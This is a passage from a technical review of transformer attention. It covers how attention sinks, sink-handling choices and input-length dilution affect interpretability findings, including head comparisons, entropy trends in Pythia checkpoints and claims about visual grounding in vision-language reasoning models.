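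The same paper gives a reason not to treat sinks as completely empty. The sink's value vector is short but tends to point away from those of the content tokens, with a typical cosine of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction). When the researchers scaled this vector down towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the model's perplexity rose steadily, whereas scaling down an empty sink would have made no difference.

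In the worked example, if A had a small opposing value vector such as (−1, 0, 0), the output would change from (2.5, 2, 0) to (0.75, 1, 0). It would shrink by more than half and turn by about 14 degrees. The output would be shortest at a sink weight of about 0.89, above which the sink's own vector would start to lengthen it again. Cunningham and Muça Cirone find the same pattern in real heads, where the output is shortest at a sink weight clearly below 1. Treating the output as halved in length with no change in direction is therefore a useful approximation for heads with a sink, but it is exact only if the sink's value vector is zero.

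### Moving attention without changing the answer

The Pixtral edit was part of a more direct test, which changed the attention weights in working models and checked their answers. Zhang and colleagues studied ten vision-language models on questions about small objects in large photographs. In some of these models, a few image tokens far from the object, called visual sinks, receive hundreds of times as much attention as the average image token. The researchers changed the keys of these sinks and left all queries and value vectors unchanged.

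In the four models with strong visual sinks in which every layer can attend to the whole prompt, the visual sinks' attention went back to the text's own sink. The text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention on the object stayed about the same. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first token of the answer hardly changed. Their KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical, was a few thousandths at most.

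This is because the visual sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median image token's and pointed in roughly the same direction as the text sink's. The edit therefore replaced one small vector with a similar one. At the layer where the visual sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

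In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image token with the most attention was never inside the object's outline before the edit, but was inside it for 47% of the images afterwards. Someone comparing the attention maps from before and after the edit would probably conclude that the model had started to attend to the object, although the object had gained no attention.

Zhang and colleagues also redirected the sinks' attention to the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention on the object to up to 2.6 times its original level, but accuracy stayed flat. The output probabilities changed more than they did after the key edit, so whether the larger weight had an effect depends on whether one measures accuracy or output probabilities.

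The Gemma-4 models are a counterexample. Most of their layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, which excludes the text's sink. Their visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the attention output at the layer where they are strongest. In the smallest model, removing their contribution left an output almost at right angles to the original. Editing the keys also changed the output probabilities much more, with a KL divergence of up to 0.53. Attention maps of Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL can look alike, with a few image tokens receiving most of the image's attention, but a change in those tokens' weights means something different in each model.

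How researchers remove a sink also matters. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) separately test subtracting 10 from the sink's score, setting its value vector to zero, and removing the whole head in image generators. Suppose A is the sink, and A, B and C have weights of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Subtracting 10 from A's score would leave A with almost no weight and raise B and C to about 0.60 and 0.40, so each would contribute four times as much as before. Setting A's value vector to zero would leave B and C unchanged. If the image changes after the score penalty, the cause may therefore be the larger contributions from the content tokens rather than the loss of the sink. Li and colleagues found that interventions on heads with strong sinks changed the results more on average than interventions on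 comparison heads, while some interventions on sink positions had little effect.

### What the debate about explanation adds

The best-known argument over attention weights began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but produced nearly the same prediction, and found them. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of a component's importance. Gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects of these changes better.

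These experiments change the weights and leave the value vectors alone, so they bear directly on changes in weight. Part of the result follows from the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If B and C had the same value vector, any division of their combined weight between them would give the same output. Even when the value vectors differ, a long row of weights can change in many ways without affecting the output. In BERT's base version, a head's value vectors have 64 entries before the output matrix is applied. For a passage of 122 tokens, keeping the output and the sum of the weights fixed imposes at most 65 conditions on 122 weights, which leaves at least 57 independent directions in which the weights can change.

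The model's own queries and keys might never produce such weights. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) challenged the assumptions behind the experiments and, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), found that the substitute weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. The exchange therefore shows that a large change in attention weights can leave a prediction the same, but not that the changes that occur naturally between two prompts or two checkpoints are usually harmless.

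### Attention without a fixed sum

Some designs weaken or remove the link between one token's score and another's weight. In sigmoid attention, a token's weight is e^score/(1 + e^score), which involves no other token. The example's exponentials of 10, 6 and 4 give weights of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.80. If A's exponential triples to 30, its weight rises to 0.97 and those of B and C stay the same, so B's weight can fall only if B's own score falls. Unlike under softmax, adding a constant to every score changes every weight, so the absolute level of a score matters.

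Another design adds an empty slot to the attention row. A simple version adds a constant of 1 to the softmax's denominator. In a learned version, training sets the slot's score separately for each head. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses a learned slot with no value vector, so attention to it adds nothing to the output.

Suppose the slot's exponential is 20. B's weight then starts at 6/40 = 0.15 and falls to 6/60 = 0.10 when A's exponential triples. The content tokens still compete with one another, but part of A's gain comes from the slot's weight. The table compares the three designs.

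| Design | B's weight before | B's weight after A's exponential triples | Effect of adding a constant to all content scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.30 | 0.15 | None |
| Softmax with an empty slot | 0.15 | 0.10 | Content tokens gain or lose weight to the slot |
| Sigmoid | 0.86 | 0.86 | Every weight changes |

The slot's score does not depend on the prompt, so it is a natural reference. The ratio of B's weight to the slot's is 0.3 both before the change (0.15/0.50) and after it (0.10/0.33), which correctly shows that B's score stayed the same. An ordinary sink is harder to use this way because its score depends on the query and may change between prompts.

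A slot can also have a learned value vector, which attention on the slot adds to the output. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a slot to every attention layer of a model that controls a simulated household robot. If the vector is long, a larger weight on the slot changes the output's direction, as a large value vector for A did above, instead of only shortening the output.

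Larchenko and colleagues' model had inherited sinks from its image encoder, where 12 positions took 32% of the attention given to the camera images. Along with the slots, they added spare tokens to absorb this attention, but early in training the sinks had not moved. They then moved the sinks to the spare tokens by editing the model's parameters, after which the attention maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers. They did not test the changes separately and have no evidence that the changes made the robot more successful.

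Even sigmoid attention does not make B's effect independent of A, because the residual stream is still normalised. Suppose a head adds (3, 2, 0) to a stream of (1, 2, 4), giving (4, 4, 4). If A then adds 5 more to the third entry while B and C add the same as before, the result is (4, 4, 9), and its first entry after normalisation falls from 1 to 0.65. B's score, weight and added vector are unchanged, but the next layer receives a smaller signal from B.

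## How attention sinks change comparisons between heads and checkpoints

Researchers who compare the attention rows of different heads, or of the same head at different checkpoints, must either keep the attention sink in each row or drop it and rescale the weights on the content tokens to sum to one. They rarely report which they did, and the choice can change the result, especially when the sink is large.

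### How large the sinks are

Published figures on sinks measure two different things. One is the average share of attention that the first token receives, which *From Attention to Activation* (2024) puts at 52% for GPT2-Medium on a standard collection of web text. The other is the share of heads that have a sink, which depends on how much attention the first token must receive for a head to count as having one.

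Gu and colleagues use a threshold of 30% average attention in texts of 64 tokens, and find sinks in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use a threshold of 80% for the Llama 3.1 models, and find sinks in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. LLaMA3-8B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model are closely related, so the gap between 99% and 46% probably comes mostly from the stricter threshold.

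Barbero and colleagues also gave the earlier figure that the first token receives roughly 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-parameter model. The analysis they refer to for details reports the 78% figure, which measures the share of heads, not attention. If 78% of heads give the first token more than 80% of their attention and the others give it none, its average share could be as low as 63%. The true average may well be near 80%, but the share of heads does not establish that.

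The two papers also differ on whether larger models have stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues find that they do in Llama 3.1, and argue that sinks limit how much tokens mix information with one another and that this matters more in a large model. Gu and colleagues compared five families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia, a set of language models with public training checkpoints. Their lower threshold may partly explain this, since a model with a sink in 99% of its heads has almost no room for an increase.

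Sinks also vary with the text and during training. When Gu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B a single token repeated many times, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to zero. In a small model they trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Attention rows from different prompts or checkpoints may therefore have sinks of very different sizes.

### Which of two heads is closer to a third

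Papamichalis and Ruane, in their preprint of August 2026, measured how often the treatment of the sink changes a simple comparison. They took three heads, p, q and r, and checked whether q or r distributes its attention more like p. Their example has a sink and two content tokens, a and b:

| Head | Sink | Token a | Token b | a and b without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80, 0.20 |
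| q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20, 0.80 |

Head q has a smaller sink than head p but divides the rest of its attention in the same 4:1 ratio. Head r has a sink the same size as p's but divides the rest 1:4.

The Euclidean distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. With the sink included, heads p and q differ by 0.20, 0.16 and 0.04, which gives a distance of 0.26. Heads p and r differ by 0, 0.06 and 0.06, which gives a distance of 0.08, so r is closer to p than q is. Without the sink, p and q are identical and r is 0.85 away from both.

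Two other common measures, cosine similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence, reverse in the same way. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two rows. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean KL divergence of the two rows from their average, so it is 0 for identical rows.

| Measure | p and q, with sink | p and r, with sink | p and q, without | p and r, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.85 |
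| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.471 |

Both answers are correct, but to different questions. Head r is closer to p in how much of its total attention each token gets, and q is closer in how it divides attention among the content tokens. A paper that reports only "these heads are similar" leaves the reader to guess which was meant. (The Aitchison distance, which compares logarithms of ratios, picks q both times in this example.)

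For the test on real models, Papamichalis and Ruane used nine language models and ViT-B/16, an image classifier. They drew 50,000 random triples of heads from each model and recorded how often dropping the sink changed which of two heads was closer to the third. If the answers with and without the sink were unrelated, they would disagree half the time.

| Model | Average sink | Cosine | Jensen-Shannon | Euclidean |
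|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.04 | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 45% | 44% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 46% | 44% | 47% |

The rates for all ten models lie between 17% and 47%. So in the two Llama models, knowing which head is closer with the sink included barely helps predict which is closer without it.

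The average sinks in the table are larger than they would be in complete rows. To give all rows the same length, Papamichalis and Ruane kept only the first 64 tokens in the language models and rescaled the weights to sum to one. In Llama-3.2-1B, windows of 32 to 128 tokens contained 60% to 71% of the original attention. The first token's average share of the complete row cannot be larger than the window's, so it must be well below 84%. Window size hardly affects the flip rates, which changed by about two points at most across the three sizes in the three models tested.

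The method also needs a single row for each head, which Papamichalis and Ruane computed by taking the geometric mean of the head's rows and rescaling it to sum to one. This enlarges the sink further. Suppose a head has the rows (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.01, 0.19). Their ordinary average is (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The geometric mean of 0.19 and 0.01 is only 0.044, so the sink has 0.90 after rescaling. In Pythia-70M, the geometric mean raises the sink from 0.08 to 0.43, which may explain why the model's flip rates are much higher than ViT's. Using ordinary averages lowers the rates for Llama-3.2-1B to between 37% and 41%, so the geometric mean accounts for only part of the effect.

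A flip rate counts every reversal equally, however close the comparison was. If q and r are almost equally far from p, a small change to the rows can reverse their order, and this counts the same as the reversal in the worked example. Dropping any token whose weight varies between heads would therefore probably flip some comparisons. ViT's first token, which collects information about the whole image, takes only 4% of the attention on average, yet dropping it flips about a fifth of the comparisons. The large sinks in the Llama models are a more plausible explanation for the increase from a fifth to 47% than for the entire 47%.

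Comparisons made "without the sink" depend on how the sink is defined. Some researchers treat only the first token as the sink, and others the first four. Switching between these definitions changed up to 21% of the Jensen-Shannon comparisons among the remaining tokens, with the largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Why heads with large sinks look alike

If two heads each give 80% of their attention to the same token, their attention can differ only in the remaining 20%. The difference is largest when each head gives its 20% to a different content token, as in (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). These rows have a Euclidean distance of 0.28 and a cosine similarity of 0.94. A reader who saw only the cosine similarity would probably think the heads were nearly interchangeable, although they attend to no content token in common.

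Papamichalis and Ruane prove general limits for when both sinks have a weight of at least s, where s is above one half. The Euclidean distance is then less than √2(1 − s), the Jensen-Shannon divergence is less than (1 − s) ln 2, and the cosine similarity is greater than s²/(s² + (1 − s)²). The first row of the table below gives the limits for attention rows with any weights.

| Minimum sink weight in both heads | Euclidean distance below | Jensen-Shannon divergence below | Cosine similarity above |
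|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.988 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.997 |

Comparisons reverse because the sink's weight differs between heads, and even a small difference can outweigh all the differences among the content tokens. If every head gave the sink the same weight s, dropping the sink and renormalising would multiply every Euclidean distance and every Jensen-Shannon divergence by 1/(1 − s). The order would stay the same, so a narrow range does not reverse any comparisons by itself.

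For example, suppose head p gives 0.95 to the sink and 0.05 to token a, head q gives 0.88 to the sink and 0.12 to token a, and head r gives 0.95 to the sink and 0.05 to token b. The Euclidean distance from p to q is about 0.10, and from p to r about 0.07. Head r is closer to p even though it attends to a different content token, because the sink's weight differs by 0.07 between p and q, which is more than the 0.05 that p gives to all content tokens combined.

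This matters for any method that starts from a list of distances, such as removing duplicate heads or grouping heads.

### Groups of BERT heads

According to Papamichalis and Ruane, Clark and colleagues grouped BERT's attention heads in 2019 by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention rows. To test how much such groups depend on the sink, Papamichalis and Ruane rebuilt the analysis with 512 passages of 128 tokens. They treated two tokens as sinks, the separator and the classification token that starts each passage. Of BERT's 144 heads, 68 give most of their attention to the separator and 12 to the classification token.

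The grouping method, average linkage, starts with each head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. Papamichalis and Ruane grouped the heads with and without the sinks, stopping at four, five, six or eight groups, and compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than random groupings would. It was between 0.01 and 0.05.

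With the sinks included, one group closely matched the 68 separator heads, with an overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) of 0.87 to 0.92. Without the sinks, the best match had an overlap of 0.46 to 0.49. This is about as low as the best match could reasonably go, since a group containing all 144 heads would score 68/144, or 0.47.

The second grouping may therefore consist of one very large group and a few small ones. That would also produce an index near zero, because a grouping that puts almost every head together separates few heads and leaves little to compare with the first grouping. The near-chance agreement does not necessarily mean that BERT's heads form a different set of clear groups without the sinks.

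Papamichalis and Ruane call the separator group an artefact of keeping the sink, which seems too strong. Those 68 heads do give most of their attention to the separator, and an analyst who wants to find such heads should keep it in the rows. But being in the group doesn't mean that the heads attend to similar words, and the evidence from the rows without sinks suggests they don't. Kobayashi's team found that a large weight on BERT's separator usually adds little to a head's output, so the words may matter more for what these heads do.

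A simpler version of the test, on rows of 64 tokens, was also run on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Groupings based on Jensen-Shannon divergence had an index of 0.02 in GPT-2 and −0.08 in Llama, again no better than chance.

### Entropy during training

Researchers also track attention during training with a single number per row, its entropy, which is the sum of −w ln w over the row's weights w. It is zero if one token has all the weight and ln n if n tokens have equal weights, so a lower value means more concentrated attention.

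In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked the average entropy of attention rows in models for images, translation, speech and text. Very low entropy, which they call entropy collapse, tended to occur when training became unstable. In one image classifier, doubling the usual learning rate reduced the entropy to nearly zero, and training failed.

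To test cause and effect, they multiplied all the attention scores by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), entropy fell to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but with lower accuracy. The experiment supports the view that extremely concentrated attention can destabilise training. It does not distinguish concentration on sinks from concentration on content tokens, because multiplying all the scores increases the weight of whichever token already has the highest score.

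To separate them, write s for the sink's weight and πⱼ for the share of the remaining attention that goes to content token j. The token's weight in the full row is then (1 − s)πⱼ. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives:

H = −s ln s − Σⱼ (1 − s)πⱼ ln((1 − s)πⱼ)

The logarithm of the product is ln(1 − s) + ln πⱼ, and the πⱼ sum to one, so:

H = [−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)] + (1 − s) × [−Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ]

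Papamichalis and Ruane write attention entropy as H = H_b(s) + (1 − s)H(content), where s is the sink's share of attention. H_b(s) is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. H(content) is the entropy of the attention weights on the content tokens after dropping the sink and rescaling.

If an attention row has one sink and 63 content tokens with equal weights, the content entropy is ln 63, or 4.14. With a sink weight of 0.10, the total entropy is 0.33 + 0.90 × 4.14 = 4.05. If the sink weight grows to 0.80, the total falls by two thirds, to 0.50 + 0.20 × 4.14 = 1.33, even though attention is still spread evenly among the content tokens.

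A change in the sink can also hide how much attention has concentrated on fewer content tokens. In one of Papamichalis and Ruane's simulations, attention became far more uneven among the content tokens from the first layer to the twelfth, but the average sink shrank from 0.70 to 0.05, so total entropy fell only from 1.73 to 1.27. In real models, total entropy and the entropy among content tokens alone can even move in opposite directions. This happens in 7 of the 15 steps between neighbouring layers in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 1 of 11 in ViT.

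Papamichalis and Ruane predicted in advance, in their code repository, that total entropy would fall across Pythia's checkpoints as the sinks emerged, while attention among the content tokens stayed about equally uneven. They measured unevenness by the spread of the logarithms of the content weights. The prediction failed for the three smaller models, where this spread changed by 57%, 72% and 85%. It roughly held for the 1-billion-parameter model, where the spread changed by 16%. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model the spread changed by 42%, so it was not stable there either.

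The spread of logarithms is very sensitive to tiny weights, so the failure does not necessarily mean that attention moved much between content tokens. If the content shares change from (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.50, 0.4999, 0.0001), the spread more than doubles, but the entropy falls by only about 6%. The paper's best-known figures come from a follow-up exploratory analysis that used content entropy instead.

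The share of the entropy collapse attributed to the growing sink is 30%, 53%, 70%, 95% and 79%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each share is 1 minus the ratio of the fall in content entropy to the fall in total entropy, measured from the first checkpoint to the one with the lowest total entropy. The paper's abstract presents these figures as evidence that most of the measured collapse is the sink growing rather than attention sharpening, but the smallest model, at 30%, does not fit that description.

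An appendix to the same paper splits each fall into the two terms of the identity. In the table below, the changes in content entropy are calculated from the percentages, except for the 1B model's, which the paper gives.

| Pythia model | Total entropy | Sink term, H_b(s) | Weighted content term, (1 − s)H(content) | Content entropy alone | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | −0.78 | +0.18 | −0.96 | −0.55 | 30% |
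| 160M | −1.55 | +0.26 | −1.81 | −0.73 | 53% |
| 410M | −2.11 | +0.23 | −2.34 | −0.63 | 70% |
| 1B | −1.58 | +0.29 | −1.88 | −0.07 | 95% |
| 1.4B | −2.01 | +0.25 | −2.26 | −0.42 | 79% |

The sink term rises in every model, and the whole fall comes from the weighted content term. This is compatible with growing sinks, because the weighted content term includes the factor 1 − s, where s is the sink's weight. In the 64-token example, changing only the sink raised the sink term by 0.18 and lowered the weighted content term by 2.90. The two terms therefore do not separate the effect of the sink from the effect of the content.

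The published shares don't directly measure the sink's effect either. They are calculated by subtracting the full fall in content entropy from the fall in total entropy, whereas the identity multiplies content entropy by 1 − s. Suppose a row's sink grows from 0.10 to 0.60 while its content entropy falls from 4 to 3. Total entropy falls by 2.05, from 3.93 to 1.87, and the published formula gives a share of 51%. The sink's growth accounts for 56% of the fall if the change in content entropy is applied first, and 81% if the change in the sink is applied first. A Shapley value would average the two orders, giving about 68%.

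When the sink grows and content entropy falls in a single row, the published formula understates the sink's contribution. The Pythia figures are averages over many rows, so this may not hold exactly for them, and an exact split would require each row's sink weight at both checkpoints. The conclusion is safest for the 1B model, whose content entropy hardly changed. In the 70M model, content entropy fell by 0.55 while total entropy fell by 0.78, so attention among the content tokens did become more concentrated.

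This does not contradict Zhai and colleagues, who use "collapse" to mean entropy close to zero. The 410M model's total entropy fell from 3.63 to 1.52, still far from zero. Papamichalis and Ruane studied checkpoints from only one model family and did not test whether a growing sink makes training unstable. Someone monitoring a training run could record the sink's weight and the content entropy separately, with almost no extra computation, and see which changed before the loss did.

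## Longer inputs and the falling share of image tokens

A longer input also lowers attention weights, because every extra token adds a term to the softmax's denominator. Researchers call this dilution. If all n tokens in an attention row have the same score, each gets a weight of 1/n, which is 1% in a 100-token prompt and 0.1% in a 1,000-token prompt.

Dilution complicates research on models that answer questions about images. Such a model turns the image into a fixed number of tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. Every token it writes joins the text that later positions can attend to, so the text grows while the image does not. Suppose the image takes up 500 tokens and all scores are equal:

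| Text tokens | All tokens | Weight per token | Image share | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 0.17% | 83% | 17% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 25% | 75% |

The image's share falls from 83% to 25% without a change in any score.

Averaging the image share over a whole response does not remove the effect of length. If all tokens have equal scores, the average share is 72% when the text grows from 100 to 300 tokens during the response, and 43% when it grows from 100 to 1,500. A model that writes longer answers would seem to attend less to the image than one that writes shorter answers, even if both had the same image share at each position.

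Real scores are unequal, so some heads lose much more than others. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives the exact weight of one target token among L tokens as 1/(1 + (L − 1)r), where r is the average of e^(s − t) over the other tokens, s is each other token's score, and t is the target's score. The paper derives this for scores that depend only on the distance between tokens, but the algebra works for any scores. Each added token makes the denominator larger, so the target's weight always falls.

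How fast it falls depends on r. If the target's score is 12 higher than every other token's, its weight is 99.6% among 600 tokens and 98.8% among 2,000. With a lead of 5, its weight drops from 20% to 7%. Dilution therefore hardly affects a head that focuses sharply on one image region, but it greatly reduces the image tokens' weight in a head that spreads its attention over the whole picture.

To keep half the attention, a token needs a lead in score that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, from 4.6 among 101 tokens to 6.9 among 1,001 and 9.2 among 10,001. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this logarithmic growth for any fixed number of high-scoring tokens. A trained model can produce only a limited range of scores, so the lead cannot keep growing. Veličković and colleagues prove in *SoftMax Is Not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2025)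 that a model's attention must spread out as the number of items grows, even when the model is trained for a task as simple as finding the largest item.

### Telling dilution from a loss of distinction

A token's weight can also fall because the model distinguishes it less clearly from the others. In *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry* (2026), Hilton-Jones, Norman and Zhu try to separate this effect from dilution by measuring attention weights relative to one another. According to Papamichalis and Ruane, the paper uses the Aitchison distance to measure how distinguishable the tokens in a row are.

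This distance between two rows is the Euclidean distance between their log weights after subtracting each row's average log weight. A simple example is a row's distance from a row of equal weights. In the table below, one token has a higher score than the others, which all have the same score.

| Case | Tokens | Token's lead in score | Token's weight | Aitchison distance from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
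| Start | 101 | 5 | 60% | 4.98 |
| 900 tokens added | 1,001 | 5 | 13% | 5.00 |
| Lead shrinks | 101 | 2.70 | 13% | 2.68 |

The weight falls from 60% to 13% in both cases, but the distance falls only when the lead shrinks.

Temperature is a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. Doubling it halves every difference between scores, and so halves the Aitchison distance. Papamichalis and Ruane prove this scaling and credit Hilton-Jones and colleagues with deriving it independently. A temperature of 1.85 would produce the smaller lead in the table. Lowering the temperature can compensate for dilution. At 0.68, the token's share would return to 60% among the 1,001 tokens.

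Hilton-Jones and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, input length alone does not make the relative differences disappear. For more realistic conditions, they work out how strongly the scores need adjusting for the model to make clear choices. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the critical factor by which the scores are multiplied grows logarithmically with input length.

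The distance from equal weights can grow with the length of the input, because it adds up the squared differences of all the tokens. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the distance is about 10 for 100 tokens and 32 for 1,000. The log-ratio between two tokens equals the difference between their scores, however many other tokens there are.

The fall in weight can still be harmful even if the distance is stable. The head's output depends on the weights, so the token contributes equally little after either change in the table.

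### Reasoning models and visual grounding

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several studies report that attention to the image falls when models do this. They interpret the fall as a loss of visual grounding, meaning that the output depends less on the image, and link it to hallucinations, such as descriptions of objects that are not there.

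*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compares attention heatmaps from one model at normal and artificially extended reasoning lengths. With longer reasoning, attention to the image tokens decreased and attention to the instruction increased, especially towards the instruction's end. Dilution cannot explain the increase, because extra reasoning tokens lower the weights of image and instruction tokens by the same factor within each head, so the average over heads also falls. If the heatmaps share a colour scale, some attention scores must have changed in the instruction's favour.

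That supports the study's interpretation better than the fall in image attention does. But the researchers lengthened the model's reasoning by steering its internal states, which can change its queries and keys directly, so the shift may come from the steering rather than the length. The paper says only that weaker grounding could lead to more hallucinations.

*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) compares reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. The reasoning models gave less attention to image tokens and more to text tokens. Dilution can produce this pattern much more easily, since the text's total share rises from 17% to 75% in the equal-score example. The paper mentions the larger number of text tokens as a possible cause. Comparing the models at the first token of their responses would give both the same token counts, because neither would have written anything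 yet.

The paper also proposes a training method that uses degraded images and misleading prompts to provoke hallucinations, which then serve as negative examples. Even if this training reduced hallucinations, that would not show that low image attention had caused them, because training changes much more than attention.

*Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) looks at individual output tokens. Attention to the image was weak where the model was very uncertain about its next token. In the middle layers, total attention to the image was lower for hallucinated tokens than for tokens grounded in the image. Dilution could explain some of this difference if hallucinated tokens tend to come later. At equal scores, the image would receive 56% of the attention from a token written after 400 text tokens, and 33% from one written after 1,000.

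The same study found that attention from grounded tokens was also concentrated on relevant regions, while attention from hallucinated tokens was more diffuse. This is harder to attribute to dilution, because extra text lowers the weights on all parts of the image by the same factor. Rescaling each head's image weights to sum to one would remove this effect of text length. The finding is still a correlation, though, and some third factor might cause an uncertain model both to hallucinate and to attend diffusely.

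A measure based on the model's output avoids the problem of the fixed total. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compares two inference paths at every step to estimate how much each token depends on the image. Between the first and second halves of the output, this dependence fell from 0.39 to 0.07 in LLaVA and from 1.13 to 0.41 in Shikra, both vision-language models. Extra tokens don't automatically lower these numbers, so the drop is better evidence of weaker grounding than a falling attention share would be. It doesn't identify the cause, however, because a caption often names the main objects first, and the words that follow may be easier to predict from the text.

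The study also tests SAFE, a decoding method that suppresses tokens with little visual dependence. Because shorter captions leave less room for errors, it measures hallucinated tokens per 100 tokens. On LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 16.0 for SAFE, 16.2 for beam search (a standard decoding method) and 17.8 for random sampling. On Shikra, SAFE did worse than two rival methods on another length-adjusted measure. These results weakly support the idea that more visual dependence means fewer hallucinations, and they don't come from changing attention.

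### Dividing by the number of tokens

One correction is to divide the image's share of attention by its share of the tokens. A result of 1 means that image tokens get the same average weight as under uniform attention. In the example with 500 image tokens, the correction gives 83%/83% = 1 before and 25%/25% = 1 after, so it removes the apparent decline.

It does so only because all the scores are equal. The next table repeats the calculation with different scores, which again stay fixed as the text grows from 100 to 1,500 tokens. Each text token has an exponential of 1. The last row adds a sink, which has an exponential of 2,000 and counts as one extra token.

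| Exponential of each image token | Image share of attention | Attention share ÷ token share | Average image weight ÷ average text weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% → 25% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 91% → 40% | 1.09 → 1.60 | 2 → 2 |
| 0.5 | 71% → 14% | 0.86 → 0.57 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| 1, with a sink | 19% → 12.5% | 0.23 → 0.50 | 1 → 1 |

In the third row, the corrected measure falls by a third although no score has changed. A researcher who corrected for token counts would still report a loss of attention to the image. With a sink, the error goes the other way, and the corrected measure more than doubles.

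The correction compares the average exponential of the image tokens with the average for the whole row, so adding text changes the result unless the new tokens happen to match the row's average. The correction also has an upper limit that rises as text is added, because the image cannot receive more than 100% of the attention. The highest possible value is 1.2 with 100 text tokens and 4 with 1,500.

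Dividing the average weight of an image token by that of a text token, excluding the sink, gives the constant results in the last column. The ratio stays constant only if the new text has the same average exponential as the old text, and that assumption can be badly wrong. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) put irrelevant passages (distractors), some easy to dismiss and some hard, alongside the passage containing the answer. It estimates that one token from a hard distractor adds as much to the softmax's denominator as 340 tokens from an easy one. Replacing 0.3% of the easy tokens with hard ones would therefore double the distractors' contribution.

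A chain of thought is text about the question the model has to answer, so its tokens could well have higher scores than the original prompt's. The average image weight would then fall relative to the average text weight even if every image token kept its score. Splitting the text into the original instruction and the reasoning would help, because the instruction has a fixed number of tokens.

Both corrections also depend on how finely the model divides the picture. Suppose one model uses 500 tokens for an image and another uses 2,000, both with 1,500 text tokens, and both give the image 25% of their attention. Dividing that 25% by the image's share of the tokens gives 1 for the first model and 0.44 for the second. Yet if the average value vector of the attended image tokens is the same, the image contributes equally to the output in both. The total share is therefore closer to what the head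 passes on than attention per token, which describes a typical image token.

### When dilution does harm

Dilution can therefore result from normalisation alone and still make the model lose information. In the equal-score example, the image contributes 0.83 times its average value vector at first and 0.25 times that vector later, while the text's share grows from 0.17 to 0.75. The studies of visual grounding could be right about the harm even if no score changed.

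How much harm this does depends on what the extra text adds. Text tokens that describe the picture may carry some of its information forward, in which case the fall in direct attention to the image overstates the loss. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) also points out that dilution by length need not affect a layer's output. It studies a task where a model must recall the most recently written bit. In its analysis, layer normalisation can protect the final prediction at any sequence length if the number of write instructions stays limited, but more writes can make dilution a problem again.

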